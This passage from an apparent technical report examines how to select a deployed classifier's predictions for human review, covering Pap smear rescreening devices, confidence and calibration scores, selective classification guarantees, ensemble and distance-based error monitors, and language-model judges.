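But the laboratory also rescreened many more slides in the AutoPap period, selecting 7,965 of 31,240 negative smears, or about 25%. If the earlier share was close to 10%, even random selection at the new rate would have found about two and a half times as many errors. Marshall adjusted for differences in volume over the period. If that adjustment covers only the number of smears arriving, and not the share rescreened, the extra rescreening could explain most of the improvement for atypical cells and low-grade lesions. The rise for high-grade lesions is too large for that explanation, but it is based on 13 slides.

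The study could not separate the two effects because the slides before and after were different. Staff may also have looked harder at slides they knew a machine had picked. The six-centre trial avoids unequal volumes by holding the budget at 10% for both methods.

### A long queue and few errors

A rival device, PAPNET, used neural networks to pick out suspicious cells and display them on a screen. *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears* (O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues, 1998) reports a test on 5,478 smears from US Air Force clinics. The smears had already passed both an initial screening and a random rescreening, so there was little left to find. PAPNET sent 1,614 of them, or 29%, for another look under the microscope. Six were rediagnosed as having atypical cells of uncertain significance, although follow-up of one patient revealed a low-grade lesion. Each extra finding cost between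 $5,825 and $33,781.

The reviews produced one new diagnosis for every 269 slides sent to the microscope. Choosing the slides better would hardly have helped with a queue of the same length, because enrichment could not exceed 3.4 with 29% of the slides in the queue, and 3.4 times a very low error rate is still very low. To make the reviews worthwhile, the laboratory would have needed a much shorter queue or a population with more missed disease.

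The harm from an uncaught error also depends on how soon the case will be checked again. *Cost-effectiveness of 3 methods to enhance the sensitivity of Papanicolaou testing* (Brown and Garber, 1999) modelled AutoPap, PAPNET and a new method of preparing slides for a hypothetical group of American women. AutoPap added survival at the lowest cost of the three. Each year of life saved cost $7,777 if women had a smear every four years, and $166,000 if they had one every year. With annual smears, next year's test offers another chance to find a slow-growing lesion, so catching it a year earlier is worth less. The same reasoning applies to a deployed model that will soon assess the same patient or customer again.

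If a machine can pick out the slides that people misread, a laboratory might do better to use it for the first screening. In *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, the full report behind the agency's summary, McCrory, Matchar and Bastian (1999) found in their model that improving the first screening was more cost-effective than improving the rescreening. According to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*, NeoPath changed its machine's algorithm and won FDA approval for primary (first) screening in 1998.

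### The case for a fixed share

The US rule on rescreening still includes some random selection. McCrory and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the 10% rescreen is costly and does little to catch more disease, but they think it may matter for assessing and maintaining quality. The regulation also requires laboratories to use the results to assess readers. A laboratory must compare each reader's reviewed cases with the laboratory's overall figures, and use the review of negative cases in setting how many slides that person may examine in a day. If a machine chose all the slides for review, a reader who happened to receive more difficult cases could look careless.

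Random selection is also simple. It needs only a list of cases and a source of random numbers. It doesn't have to learn from past errors or be revalidated when the primary model changes. Its enrichment averages 1, whereas a score that has gone wrong can do worse. When Gulati and Wunder moved one variant of their probe from one set of mathematics problems to another, its AUROC fell to 0.448, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

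A random draw is also hard to manipulate, as long as nobody learns the selection in advance. A vendor that supplies both a model and the score for auditing it could make the model look better by tuning the score to miss the model's typical mistakes. The vendor can't influence a random draw this way if the customer makes it.

The strongest argument for random review is that it is unbiased. Every error has the same chance of selection, including one that the score places at the bottom of the list. Targeted review finds more errors, but not a representative sample of them. Among the archived slides, the tenth that AutoPap ranked highest contained 82% of the high-grade lesions but only 34% of the atypical glandular cells. A laboratory that learned about its mistakes only from those slides would underestimate how often it missed glandular abnormalities. A random sample keeps the types of error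 in proportion, so the laboratory can also use it to estimate the overall error rate.

Even when cases are selected without bias, reviewers' mistakes can make the measurement inaccurate. Most American laboratories that rely on rescreening report detecting well over 95% of abnormal smears, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, while large blinded studies find about 80%. The second reader misses many of the same slides as the first, and the laboratory records each slide that both miss as a correct negative.

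An organisation can split its budget between targeted and random review. In the 10,000-prediction example, suppose the last 100 places in the targeted tenth would contain 8 errors. Using those places for a random sample of predictions from outside the queue would find about 3 errors instead. This would reduce the $17,400 saving by about $800, but the organisation would regularly check predictions that it had ranked as unlikely to be wrong.

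## Can the model's own uncertainty reveal its mistakes?

Reviewers need a score that ranks predictions so they can choose which ones to check, and the easiest scores to get come from the primary model itself. A classifier usually produces a number for every possible answer, so checking how far the top answer was ahead of the others takes almost no extra computation.

### Three scores from the same numbers

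The last layer of a neural network classifier gives each class a raw number. A function called softmax then turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, as probabilities do, but it does not ensure that they are accurate probabilities.

Suppose a model sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and collapsed lung. For X-ray A, its probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. For X-ray B, they are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The simplest confidence score is the highest class probability. The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes:

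entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With three classes, it is highest when they are all equally likely, at 1.58 bits. For X-ray A, it is 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 1.23 bits.

| Score | X-ray A | X-ray B | Which to review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | B |
| Margin | 0.05 | 0.15 | A |
| Entropy | 1.23 bits | 1.54 bits | B |

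The margin ranks A first because normal and pneumonia are nearly tied. The other two scores rank B first because B's probability is more spread out across the classes. With only two classes, as with the head scan, all three scores produce the same order.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten predictions with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and take a weighted average of the gaps.

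A score can be well calibrated and still rank errors badly. If a model is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every prediction, its calibration is perfect, but the score is useless for choosing which cases to review. Another model might assign 60% to every wrong prediction and 70% to every right one. Those scores are badly calibrated, yet a reviewer who started with the lowest would find all the errors first.

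A fixed review budget needs only good ranking, but the break-even rule also needs calibration.

The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a constant before the softmax. This can change the order of cases ranked by their highest probability if there are three or more classes, but not if there are two. For example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the highest probability from 0.50 to 0.55 for X-ray A and from 0.45 to 0.57 for X-ray B, so B then ranks above A.

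In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) report that such changes rarely help much. They tested several methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling improved calibration but barely improved the ranking of errors. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. They also advise against histogram binning, a calibration method that gives every prediction in a band of scores the same score, because reviewers then have to choose at random within the band.

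One model can be worse calibrated than another and still rank its errors better. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compared the better of two small image models with an average of both on 917 images of single cells. Accuracy was similar, at 96.6% for the single model and 97.3% for the average. The average had the larger calibration error, 3.4 percentage points against 2.5, but it ranked errors better. A reviewer who started with the least confident images would have had to check 27% of them to find all 25 of the average's errors, and 82% to find all 31 of the single model's.

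Averaging the models' probabilities pulls them towards the middle, which can hurt calibration. But it also lowers confidence when only one model makes a confident mistake, so that mistake moves up the review queue. The difference between 27% and 82% is not very reliable, because each figure depends on a single image, the most confident error. The averaged predictions also missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single model, and in screening a missed abnormality is more harmful than a false alarm.

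### A threshold with a guarantee

*Selective classification* is the study of models that answer only when they are confident enough. In this field, *coverage* means the share of predictions accepted without review, so a 5% review budget gives 95% coverage. *Selective risk* is another name for residual risk. A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage.

For a model that is 96% accurate, a random ranking gives a flat line at 4% risk. A perfect ranking keeps the risk at zero until coverage reaches 96%. After that, only wrong predictions are left to accept, so the risk climbs to 4% at full coverage. Useful scores fall between these two lines.

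Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better. In the Pap smear study, the area was 0.0022 for the averaged models and 0.0045 for the single one. The averaged models did better in all five test splits, which is stronger evidence than the position of one image. Like AUROC, though, the area gives weight to review budgets that few organisations would use.

An organisation may prefer to set a limit on residual risk and let the number of reviews follow. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose a threshold that meets such a limit with high probability. Their method needs a finished model, a confidence score and a set of labelled cases:

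1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above it, and calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
3. If that rate is below the limit, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Repeat, halving the search range each time.

Suppose 300 labelled cases pass a confidence threshold fixed in advance, and the model's predictions are correct on all of them. If the true error rate for such cases were 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no errors (0.99³⁰⁰). The organisation can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Trying several thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so the method requires stronger evidence at each step.

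Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their network got about 6.5% of the images wrong. They used about 5,000 labelled images to choose thresholds and a similar number to test them, and allowed each guarantee a 0.1% chance of failing. Under those settings, they would need 943 labelled images above a threshold to guarantee an error rate below 1% there, even if the network got all 943 right.

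| Limit on residual risk | Share sent to review | Residual risk in the test | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 0.9% | 89% |
| 2% | 15.3% | 1.5% | 80% |
| 3% | 10.3% | 2.6% | 64% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 4.9% | 28% |

The recall figures are approximate and come from applying the residual-risk formula to the 6.5% error rate. Reviewing about a tenth of the images would catch nearly two thirds of the errors, so the highest class probability alone can work well on familiar data. The method is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

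The guarantee covers the average error rate among accepted cases, so it is of little use for judging any single case. It also holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. Rabanser and Papernot tested what happens when they don't, using tissue slides from a different hospital system and digitally corrupted photographs. As the corruption became more severe, the curve moved further from the ideal and the model made more errors with high confidence. A threshold chosen before such a shift would still accept those errors, and residual risk could rise well above the guaranteed limit.

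### Confidence in language models

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. If the whole answer is a label such as "yes" or "no", that token's probability works much like a class probability.

Longer answers are harder to score because the token probabilities multiply. If every token has a probability of 98%, a 5-token answer has a probability of 90% and a 20-token answer has 67%. Ranking answers by this product would send long ones to review just because they are long. Averaging over the tokens reduces the problem, but the average still reflects how predictable the wording is as well as how likely the claim is to be true.

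When a provider does not release token probabilities, a user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) compares such scores for yes-or-no classification. In more than 97% of cases, the stated confidence was at least 50%. In the rest, the model's stated confidence in its answer implied that the opposite answer was more likely.

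Stated confidence can also be too coarse for choosing a small number of cases to review. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, stating 80% confidence for 200 of them and 95% for the others. If reviewers have time for 50, they should choose from the 200, but the score doesn't distinguish between those answers, so they would have to pick among those at random. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence scores for image classification, accounts for ties by averaging the results over random orders of the tied cases.

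Saketos and colleagues used agreement among repeated answers as their score. This score also works without access to token probabilities, but generating 20 answers takes roughly 20 times as much computing as generating one. It misses errors that the model makes consistently, such as the wrong medical exam answers that their larger model gave 20 times out of 20.

### What if the training data had been different?

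A statistical method called the bootstrap tests how much a prediction depends on the model's training data by training new models, rather than asking the same model repeatedly. Each new model learns from a random draw of the original training set, with some examples repeated and others left out. A wide spread in the new models' predictions suggests that the original prediction was sensitive to the choice of training examples.

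Training dozens of models is expensive. Schulam and Saria therefore developed resampling uncertainty estimation, which approximates the bootstrap using a single finished model:

new parameters ≈ old parameters − H⁻¹ × L × (w − 1)

Here w counts how often each training example appears in the new draw. L holds the gradient of each example's loss, which gives the direction to move the parameters to change the model's error on that example. H describes the curvature of the total loss, and its inverse determines how far the parameters move. The parameters shift to fit an example better if it appears twice, and an omitted example no longer influences them. The method repeats this for many draws and uses the spread of the resulting predictions as the uncertainty score.

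Schulam and Saria tested their score with small networks on eight datasets where the model predicts a number. They counted a prediction as wrong if it missed the true value by more than a chosen tolerance. The score generally detected errors better than three alternatives. But on data from a power plant, every method had an AUROC below 0.56, barely better than chance. If errors come mainly from noise that affects all inputs equally, no score of this type can do much better.

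The method needs the model's parameters and gradients from its training data, which a hospital using a commercial product would not normally have. For large models, the curvature calculation also requires a great deal of computation without further approximations.

Another shortcut, called Monte Carlo dropout, is to repeat the prediction with random parts of the network switched off. It does not always improve on plain confidence, the highest class probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the two scores on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, accepting the 60% of predictions rated most certain by each score. The accepted predictions had an error rate of about 10% with the highest class probability and more than 20% with dropout.

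### A score for consistency

In September 2026, Banerjee and colleagues combined several trained models with small changes to the input. For a two-class problem, their score is

consistency = |average probability − 0.5| − average change under small perturbations

The first term is the ensemble margin, the distance between the models' average probability and an even split. The second is how much each model's probability moves on average when the input changes slightly. The changes are made to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the input inside the model, so the words stay the same.

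Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 that two sentences mean the same thing. The average is 0.8, so the margin from 0.5 is 0.3. If small perturbations move the probabilities by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. If another pair of sentences has the same probabilities but they move by 0.20 on average, its score is 0.10. With a threshold of 0.2, only the second pair goes to a reviewer.

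The researchers used four datasets. The task in MRPC is to predict whether two sentences have the same meaning; in SST-2, whether a film review is positive; in Adult, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year; and in Bank, whether a client will open a term deposit. For each combination of dataset and language model, they built a pool of 100 versions that started from the same pretrained model but used different random seeds. Each version had an error rate within three percentage points of the best. They then drew 500 random ensembles of each size, from a single model up to 30 in the text tasks.

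The table sums their published outcome counts and shows the totals as percentages of all test cases. Each cell gives the average result for one model, then for ten.

| Dataset and model | Sent to review | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT | 20.7 → 30.6 | 8.3 → 11.1 | 6.8 → 2.9 |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 16.0 → 21.5 | 6.1 → 6.4 | 6.1 → 3.2 |
| SST-2, BERT | 15.4 → 19.1 | 5.1 → 5.1 | 3.2 → 2.1 |
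| Bank, T0 | 23.6 → 26.2 | 9.7 → 10.4 | 10.2 → 8.2 |
| Adult, T0 | 24.9 → 28.2 | 9.6 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 6.6 |

Using ten models instead of one reduced missed errors in every row of the table, and much of the reduction came from the first few added models. With three BERT models on MRPC, missed errors had already fallen to 3.6%, and 29.5% of cases were sent for review.

But the larger ensembles also sent more cases to reviewers, so the review budgets were unequal. On SST-2, reviewers would have checked about a quarter more cases with ten models than with one, without seeing any more errors. Missed errors fell because averaging made the predictions more accurate. On MRPC with BERT, the ensemble did send reviewers more errors, but it required almost 50% more reviews. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how many errors a single model would have caught with that larger budget.

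The audit tests also don't compare the consistency score with plain confidence. A separate experiment suggests that the perturbation term may add little once there are several models. For ten BERT models on MRPC, the full score had a correlation of 0.89 with disagreement within the pool of 100, and the ensemble margin alone had a correlation of 0.88. An organisation that can run ten models could reasonably try the margin first.

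### Confident errors

Using all 100 models did not solve the problem either. On the Bank data, the full pool would have sent about 36% of cases to reviewers and still missed about 29% of its own errors. In those missed cases, the average probability was so far on the wrong side of the decision threshold that small perturbations did not trigger a flag.

The 100 models shared a pretrained starting point and training examples. Averaging them can reduce mistakes caused by chance during training, but it cannot supply information that was missing from the data. If most of the collapsed lungs in a training set already had a chest drain in place, every model trained on it might learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. All of them could then confidently miss an untreated collapsed lung. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a prediction that is consistent across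 the full set of models will probably be consistent in a small ensemble too, but a consistent prediction can still be wrong.

Good test results cannot rule out this kind of failure. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that are identical except that one gives weight to an extra input, which could represent a sensor channel that is silent in normal conditions. This input is always zero in the test data, so both models produce the same predictions and confidence scores on that data. When the input becomes active in use, the extra weight changes some correct predictions to wrong ones, and if the weight is large, the wrong predictions can have high confidence.

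This proves that such pairs can exist, but not that they are common. It also applies only to checks of inputs, labels and outputs made before the change. Probes of the model's internal activations can use other evidence, and so can independently built monitors. Reviewing a random sample of high-confidence predictions can show how often they are wrong.

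## Does a separate monitoring model find more errors?

A separate monitor helps only if it adds information that the primary model's confidence score lacks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely beat simple confidence at finding errors. A fair test therefore compares a monitor with simple confidence when both select the same number of cases for review. Monitors differ mainly in where they get their extra information.

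| Type of monitor | Input for each case | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error predictor | The primary model's class probabilities, or features of the input | Past predictions labelled right or wrong | An estimate of whether the prediction is wrong |
| Distance score | The case's position in the raw data or in the primary model's internal representation | Familiar cases, often with their true classes, but no record of errors | A distance, or a ratio of distances |
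| Independent models | The same case, or another description of it | Cases with true answers for the same task | How many models agree with the primary model |

### Predicting errors from the model's probabilities

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, built error predictors for three image tasks: identifying 37 breeds of cat and dog, diagnosing seven kinds of skin lesion, and grading prostate tissue. They ran each primary model on its own training images, recorded the probability it gave to every class, and labelled each prediction right or wrong. Then they trained a set of decision trees to tell the right predictions from the wrong ones using only those probabilities. For a new image, the trees take the primary model's probabilities and return "correct" or "error".

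The researchers compared the trees with a plain rule that flags a prediction when its highest class probability is below the average. The table gives the result for the trees, then for the rule. The shares flagged and the error recall are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Predictions flagged | Flags that were real errors | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 11% / 34% | 62% / 51% | 28% / 76% |
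| Skin lesions | 12% / 33% | 67% / 45% | 39% / 72% |
| Prostate tissue | 6% / 36% | 49% / 48% | 10% / 54% |

The trees' flags were more often right, but this doesn't show that the trees ranked cases better, because they flagged far fewer. On prostate tissue, the trees flagged about a sixth as many cases as the plain rule and were hardly more precise, so plain confidence would probably have found more errors if both had flagged the same number of cases. The training data may be part of the problem. A network usually fits its own training images closely, so its errors on them may be few and unlike its errors on new images.

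This system corrects errors automatically and sends no cases to a reviewer. A second set of trees predicts whether a flagged error crosses an important boundary, such as the one between benign and malignant. If so, the system switches to the most probable diagnosis on the other side. For skin lesions, errors across that boundary fell from 220 to 145. The whole improvement came from benign lesions called malignant, which fell from 153 to 75. Malignant lesions called benign rose from 67 to 70, so the system would not have helped a clinic worried mainly about missed cancers.

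An error predictor can also learn from the input. The small classifiers in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025) predict a language model's errors from how predictable the words in a text are and how that varies across a sentence. They did better than classifiers that used only simple summaries of the word probabilities. On idioms and metaphors, the classifiers using simple summaries often detected none of the errors made by several of the larger models.

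### Distance from familiar data

A prediction looks doubtful if the case lies closer to training examples of some other class than to those of the predicted class. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turned this idea into the Trust Score:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

Suppose a model calls a chest X-ray normal. If the nearest normal X-ray in the training data is 4 units away and the nearest one with pneumonia is 2 units away, the score is 0.5 and the case should go near the front of the queue. If those distances are instead 2 and 6, the score is 3. Before measuring, the method can discard outliers from each class so that one mislabelled X-ray doesn't distort the result.

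The distances can be computed from the raw data or from activations inside a network, and later layers generally worked better. In tests, the Trust Score identified correct predictions better than the model's own confidence when the data had a small or moderate number of dimensions, but high-dimensional data were harder. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a low score means the model probably disagrees with the best possible classifier. Such disagreement doesn't always mean the model is wrong, because even the best possible classifier is often wrong on ambiguous cases.

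*An Explainable and Actionable Mistrust Scoring Framework for Model Monitoring* (Bhaskhar, Rubin and Lee-Messer, 2022) describes a related system called TRUST-LAPSE. It scores each case by comparing its internal representation with those of a sample of training cases, using both distance and direction. It then tests whether a run of 25 to 50 consecutive scores could plausibly come from the same distribution as the training scores. This makes it better suited to detecting a change in a stream of data than to picking out one bad prediction.

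Their tests measured how well the system recognised unfamiliar data. In one, they trained a seizure detector on patients aged 20 to 60 at Stanford, then checked whether the system's score could pick out recordings from younger patients and from another hospital system. The AUROC was 0.77. This figure doesn't measure how well the score finds errors, because a detector can misread familiar recordings and read unfamiliar ones correctly.

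In *ShiftGuard*'s image test, adding distance to confidence made error detection worse. The most common mistakes were dogs labelled as cats and cats labelled as dogs. The network had trained on many images of both, so distance from familiar data could hardly reveal those errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) offers a more general explanation. The features that place an image near one class and far from the others also produce a high class probability, so most distance scores repeat what confidence already shows. A score can still add useful information by measuring how typical the image is of its class in features that barely affect confidence. Shin and Kim found that this signal helped more where confidence alone worked poorly.

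### Five networks checking one program

The commercial program that reads head scans at Stanford returns "bleed" or "no bleed" and marks suspicious slices, but it gives no confidence score. A hospital that wants to rank the program's predictions therefore needs a separate monitor. Fang and colleagues built one from five networks, called the Ensembled Monitoring Model. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in October 2025, according to Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*.

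The five networks have different architectures, and each was trained on 18,370 head scans from a public competition dataset. The program's maker does not disclose its training data, so the program may have been trained on the same scans, which would make shared errors more likely. The researchers also monitored an open-source program, which they trained on half of the public scans. They trained its monitor on the other half to keep the training data separate.

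The preprint gives these counts for the commercial program on the 2,919 test scans:

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If the hospital flagged every scan on which at least one network disagreed, these counts imply that radiologists would review 1,302 scans (45%), which would contain 454 of the 592 errors (77%). The error rate among the unflagged scans would be 8.5%, compared with 20.3% overall. The other 138 errors would be missed because all five networks agreed with the wrong reading. Stanford Medicine describes these failures as 4% of cases, which is roughly their share of all scans, but they make up 23% of the errors.

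This calculation uses the stored test scans, in which bleeds were unusually common. At the hospital's bleed rate of about 17%, the same rule would still flag about 45% of scans if bleeds were equally hard to detect. Only about one in six of those flagged scans would be a real error, compared with one in three in the test set.

Fang and colleagues chose much stricter thresholds, based on advice from radiologists and on the program's accuracy at each level of agreement. They flagged a positive reading if at most two of the five networks agreed with it, and a negative reading only if none did. Judging by the published accuracy gains, the rule for negative readings caught roughly a fifth of the missed bleeds. Flagging any disagreement would have caught 78% of them but sent more than half of all negative readings to review.

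Reviewing doubtful positive readings improves accuracy more when bleeds are rare, because more of the positive readings are wrong. As the share of patients with a bleed fell from 30% to 5%, the relative gain in accuracy for positive readings rose from 4.7% to 38%, while false alarms fell from 0.89% to 0.14%. For negative readings, the gain shrinks as bleeds become rarer. At 15% prevalence, it roughly equaled the false-alarm rate, and Fang and colleagues concluded that flagging negative readings was worthwhile only at 30%.

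That conclusion assumes that a needless second look is about as bad as a missed bleed. The same published figures imply that even at 5% prevalence, about one in five flagged negative readings would be wrong. That is far above the 3.1% break-even in the earlier example, but a radiologist who finds no error in four out of five flagged scans might start to ignore the flags.

Training a monitor like this takes labelled scans, so the researchers tested how many it needs by retraining the networks on half, a quarter and a twentieth of the data. Error detection generally got worse with less data, but adding scans to an already large training set helped little. The preprint reports that gains level off at about 10,000 scans, while *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), gives about a quarter of the dataset, or some 4,600 scans. Adding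 networks also helped, and four or five is a sensible starting point.

At 5% prevalence, however, small networks trained on only 918 scans did best among the four combinations of network size and training data that the researchers compared. They suggest that large networks trained on all the scans had adapted too closely to that dataset, in which about 41% of patients had a bleed. According to the brief, the monitor also performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups.

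### Two accounts of the same incident

Disagreement can be more informative when the models receive different evidence. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, tested this on reports to NASA's aviation safety system. Models predicted whether an analyst had classed the main problem as one with the aircraft itself. One model read the account by the person who reported the incident, typically 178 words or word-like units long, and another read the analyst's summary, typically 19. The models disagreed on 11.3% of the test cases.

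The table shows the share of the summary model's errors that reviewers would see if they started with the disagreements, and if they started with that model's least confident predictions. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Review budget | Disagreements first | Lowest confidence first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 42% | 36% |
| 20% | 65% | 59% |
| 30% | 78% | 74% |

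Disagreement did better at every budget from 1% to 30%, probably because the models made partly different mistakes. Of the cases that at least one model got wrong, both were wrong on only about a third. In the audit tests by Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, all the models read the same inputs and made many of the same errors.

The researchers ran this comparison after seeing other results. They had also balanced the data so that half the cases were aircraft problems, so the 11.3% is not an estimate of the workload in real use. The analyst who writes the summary also assigns the category, so the method could check classifications analysts have already made but couldn't help screen new reports as they arrive.

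A disagreement may also come from an error in the record rather than in the prediction. In another part of the study, GE Aerospace engineers and an academic colleague examined 168 repair reports for which a model's prediction differed from the parts recorded as replaced. They judged that in 126 reports the prediction matched the technician's description and the parts record did not, and that only 35 were clear model errors. They could see the prediction, which may have swayed them. Still, an error predictor trained on records like these would learn to treat many reasonable predictions as mistakes.

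### Testing a new ranking before relying on it

Under distribution shift, a ranking that worked on old data may miss the new errors, and nobody knows in advance which alternative ranking will find them. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) uses part of the review budget to find out which one does. The paper studies detectors that label network activity as an attack or as normal, with one type of attack left out of the training data. A detector can confidently label such an attack as normal, which puts it far down a queue that starts with the least confident predictions.

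Their alternative ranking combines the detector's probabilities for each item of activity with the average probabilities of the items linked to it, then measures how unusual that combination is for the predicted class. A device labelled normal would rank high if its neighbours were labelled as attackers, but it would rank lower if it resembled a shared server, because servers often have such neighbours.

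With a budget of 1,000 reviews, PairAudit works as follows:

1. Take the 1,000 least confident predictions as the original queue.
2. Choose the 333 predictions outside the queue that the new ranking puts highest, and the 333 inside it that the new ranking puts lowest.
3. Match these into 333 pairs, draw 25 pairs at random and have a reviewer check all 50 predictions.
4. Count the pairs in which only the newcomer was wrong, and those in which only the queued prediction was wrong.
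5. Use the counts to estimate the probability that swapping the other 308 pairs would find more errors. Swap them if it is at least 95% and at least three pairs have favoured one side or the other. Keep the original cases if it is below 5%. Otherwise, check more pairs, up to about half the budget.
6. Spend the remaining 642 reviews on the least confident of the other cases in the original queue.

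Each member of a tested pair takes one review, so testing 25 pairs removes 25 cases from the end of the original queue. The table shows how many errors reviewers corrected on average when they could check 10% of the items, and it includes a queue ranked by Trust Score.

| Dataset and unseen attack | Lowest confidence | PairAudit | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, fuzzing | 225 | 328 | 201 |
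| CICIDS, Hulk denial of service | 1,098 | 1,887 | 1,984 |
| X-IIoTID, ransom denial of service | 440 | 781 | 399 |
| TON, cross-site scripting | 383 | 463 | 550 |

PairAudit adopted the new ranking in every run on these four tasks, usually after using 5% to 7% of the budget on the test. Trust Score corrected the most errors on two tasks but fewer than plain confidence on the other two. Results from medical imaging are similarly mixed. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a benchmark in which no score was best across all the shifts tested.

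Some of PairAudit's gain comes from its new ranking putting predictions of "normal" first. With only two labels, the detector can get an unseen attack wrong only by calling it normal. The confidence and Trust Score queues in the table did not have this priority. When Tao and Jiang added it to the confidence queue on two of the tasks, PairAudit still corrected more errors. The new ranking can also lead reviewers to miss errors on familiar activity. On X-IIoTID, they corrected 461 more errors on the unseen attack but 121 fewer on familiar activity.

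In the failure case, the data were a network of physicists linked by joint papers, and the model predicted each person's field. The researchers removed one field from the model's possible answers, so it misclassified everyone in that field. The original queue of 1,282 cases contained 1,120 errors. PairAudit rejected the new ranking after 66 reviews in all 1,800 runs, but the test still led to about 23 fewer corrections. Adopting the new ranking without a test would have led to 257 fewer, and using Trust Score would have led to 204 fewer.

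A new ranking was adopted every time, but Tao and Jiang selected their tasks retrospectively, so this result may overstate how often a new ranking helps. They also assume that reviewers are always right, that every review takes the same time and that every error matters equally.

### Why not improve the primary model instead?

Evidently AI's *Can you build a machine learning model to monitor another model?* (2021), a blog post by a monitoring software company, argues that models that predict another model's errors are usually pointless. A second model can learn to predict errors only if they follow a pattern, and in that case the organisation should retrain the primary model to learn the pattern instead. A second model with the same inputs will also miss the primary model's errors.

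The skin lesion results partly support this view. Automatic error correction raised accuracy at telling benign lesions from malignant ones from 85.5% to 90.4%. But most of that improvement was available without a second model, since the same kind of network reached 89.4% when Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained it directly to make this distinction.

The objection does not apply to errors that can be predicted but not corrected. Suppose a model misreads 30% of blurred scans and 2% of clear ones. A monitor can learn that blur predicts errors, but retraining cannot restore detail that the scan never captured. Reversing a yes-or-no prediction helps only if it is more likely wrong than right. At a 30% chance of error, the model's answer is still the best automatic choice, but the chance of error is far above the 3.1% at which a review is worthwhile.

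The aviation reports show the same pattern in real data. When the two models agreed, they were right 93.1% of the time. When they disagreed, even the better one was close to chance, so disagreement was a good reason to ask a person which answer was right. Averaging the two models' probabilities improved performance by only 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points over the better model on a measure that combines precision and recall.

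Evidently AI accepts one exception, for models that an organisation cannot retrain because a supplier owns them or regulation prevents changes. The head-scan program fits that description, but the hospital could still replace it. The program missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the test set, and the published counts don't show how many of those a majority vote of the five monitoring networks would have found. If the vote is more accurate than the program, the hospital might do better to use the five networks for the first reading.

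Even an organisation that owns its model may need a monitor while it prepares a new version. It cannot train a detector on a new type of attack until someone has found and labelled examples, and reviewing suspicious cases is one way to get them. The retrained detector will make different errors, so an error predictor trained on the old ones will also need new training data.

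## Can one language model check another's answers?

A general-purpose language model can act as a monitor without being trained on the primary model's past errors, because the organisation can describe the task to it in words. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM (large language model) judge.

### From a verdict to a place in the queue

The monitor can read the question and the primary model's answer and decide whether the answer is right. Alternatively, it can answer the question itself without seeing the primary model's answer, and software then compares the two answers.

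*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as judges. Each judge received the instructions, the permitted labels with their meanings, and the material to judge. It returned one label, plus a probability for every permitted label.

A review queue should rank answers by the probability that they are wrong, which differs from the monitor's confidence in its verdict. Suppose the monitor calls answer A wrong with 90% probability, answer B right with 60% and answer C right with 95%. The probabilities of error are 90%, 40% and 5%, so the reviewer should start with A. A queue that started with the least confident verdict would put B first.

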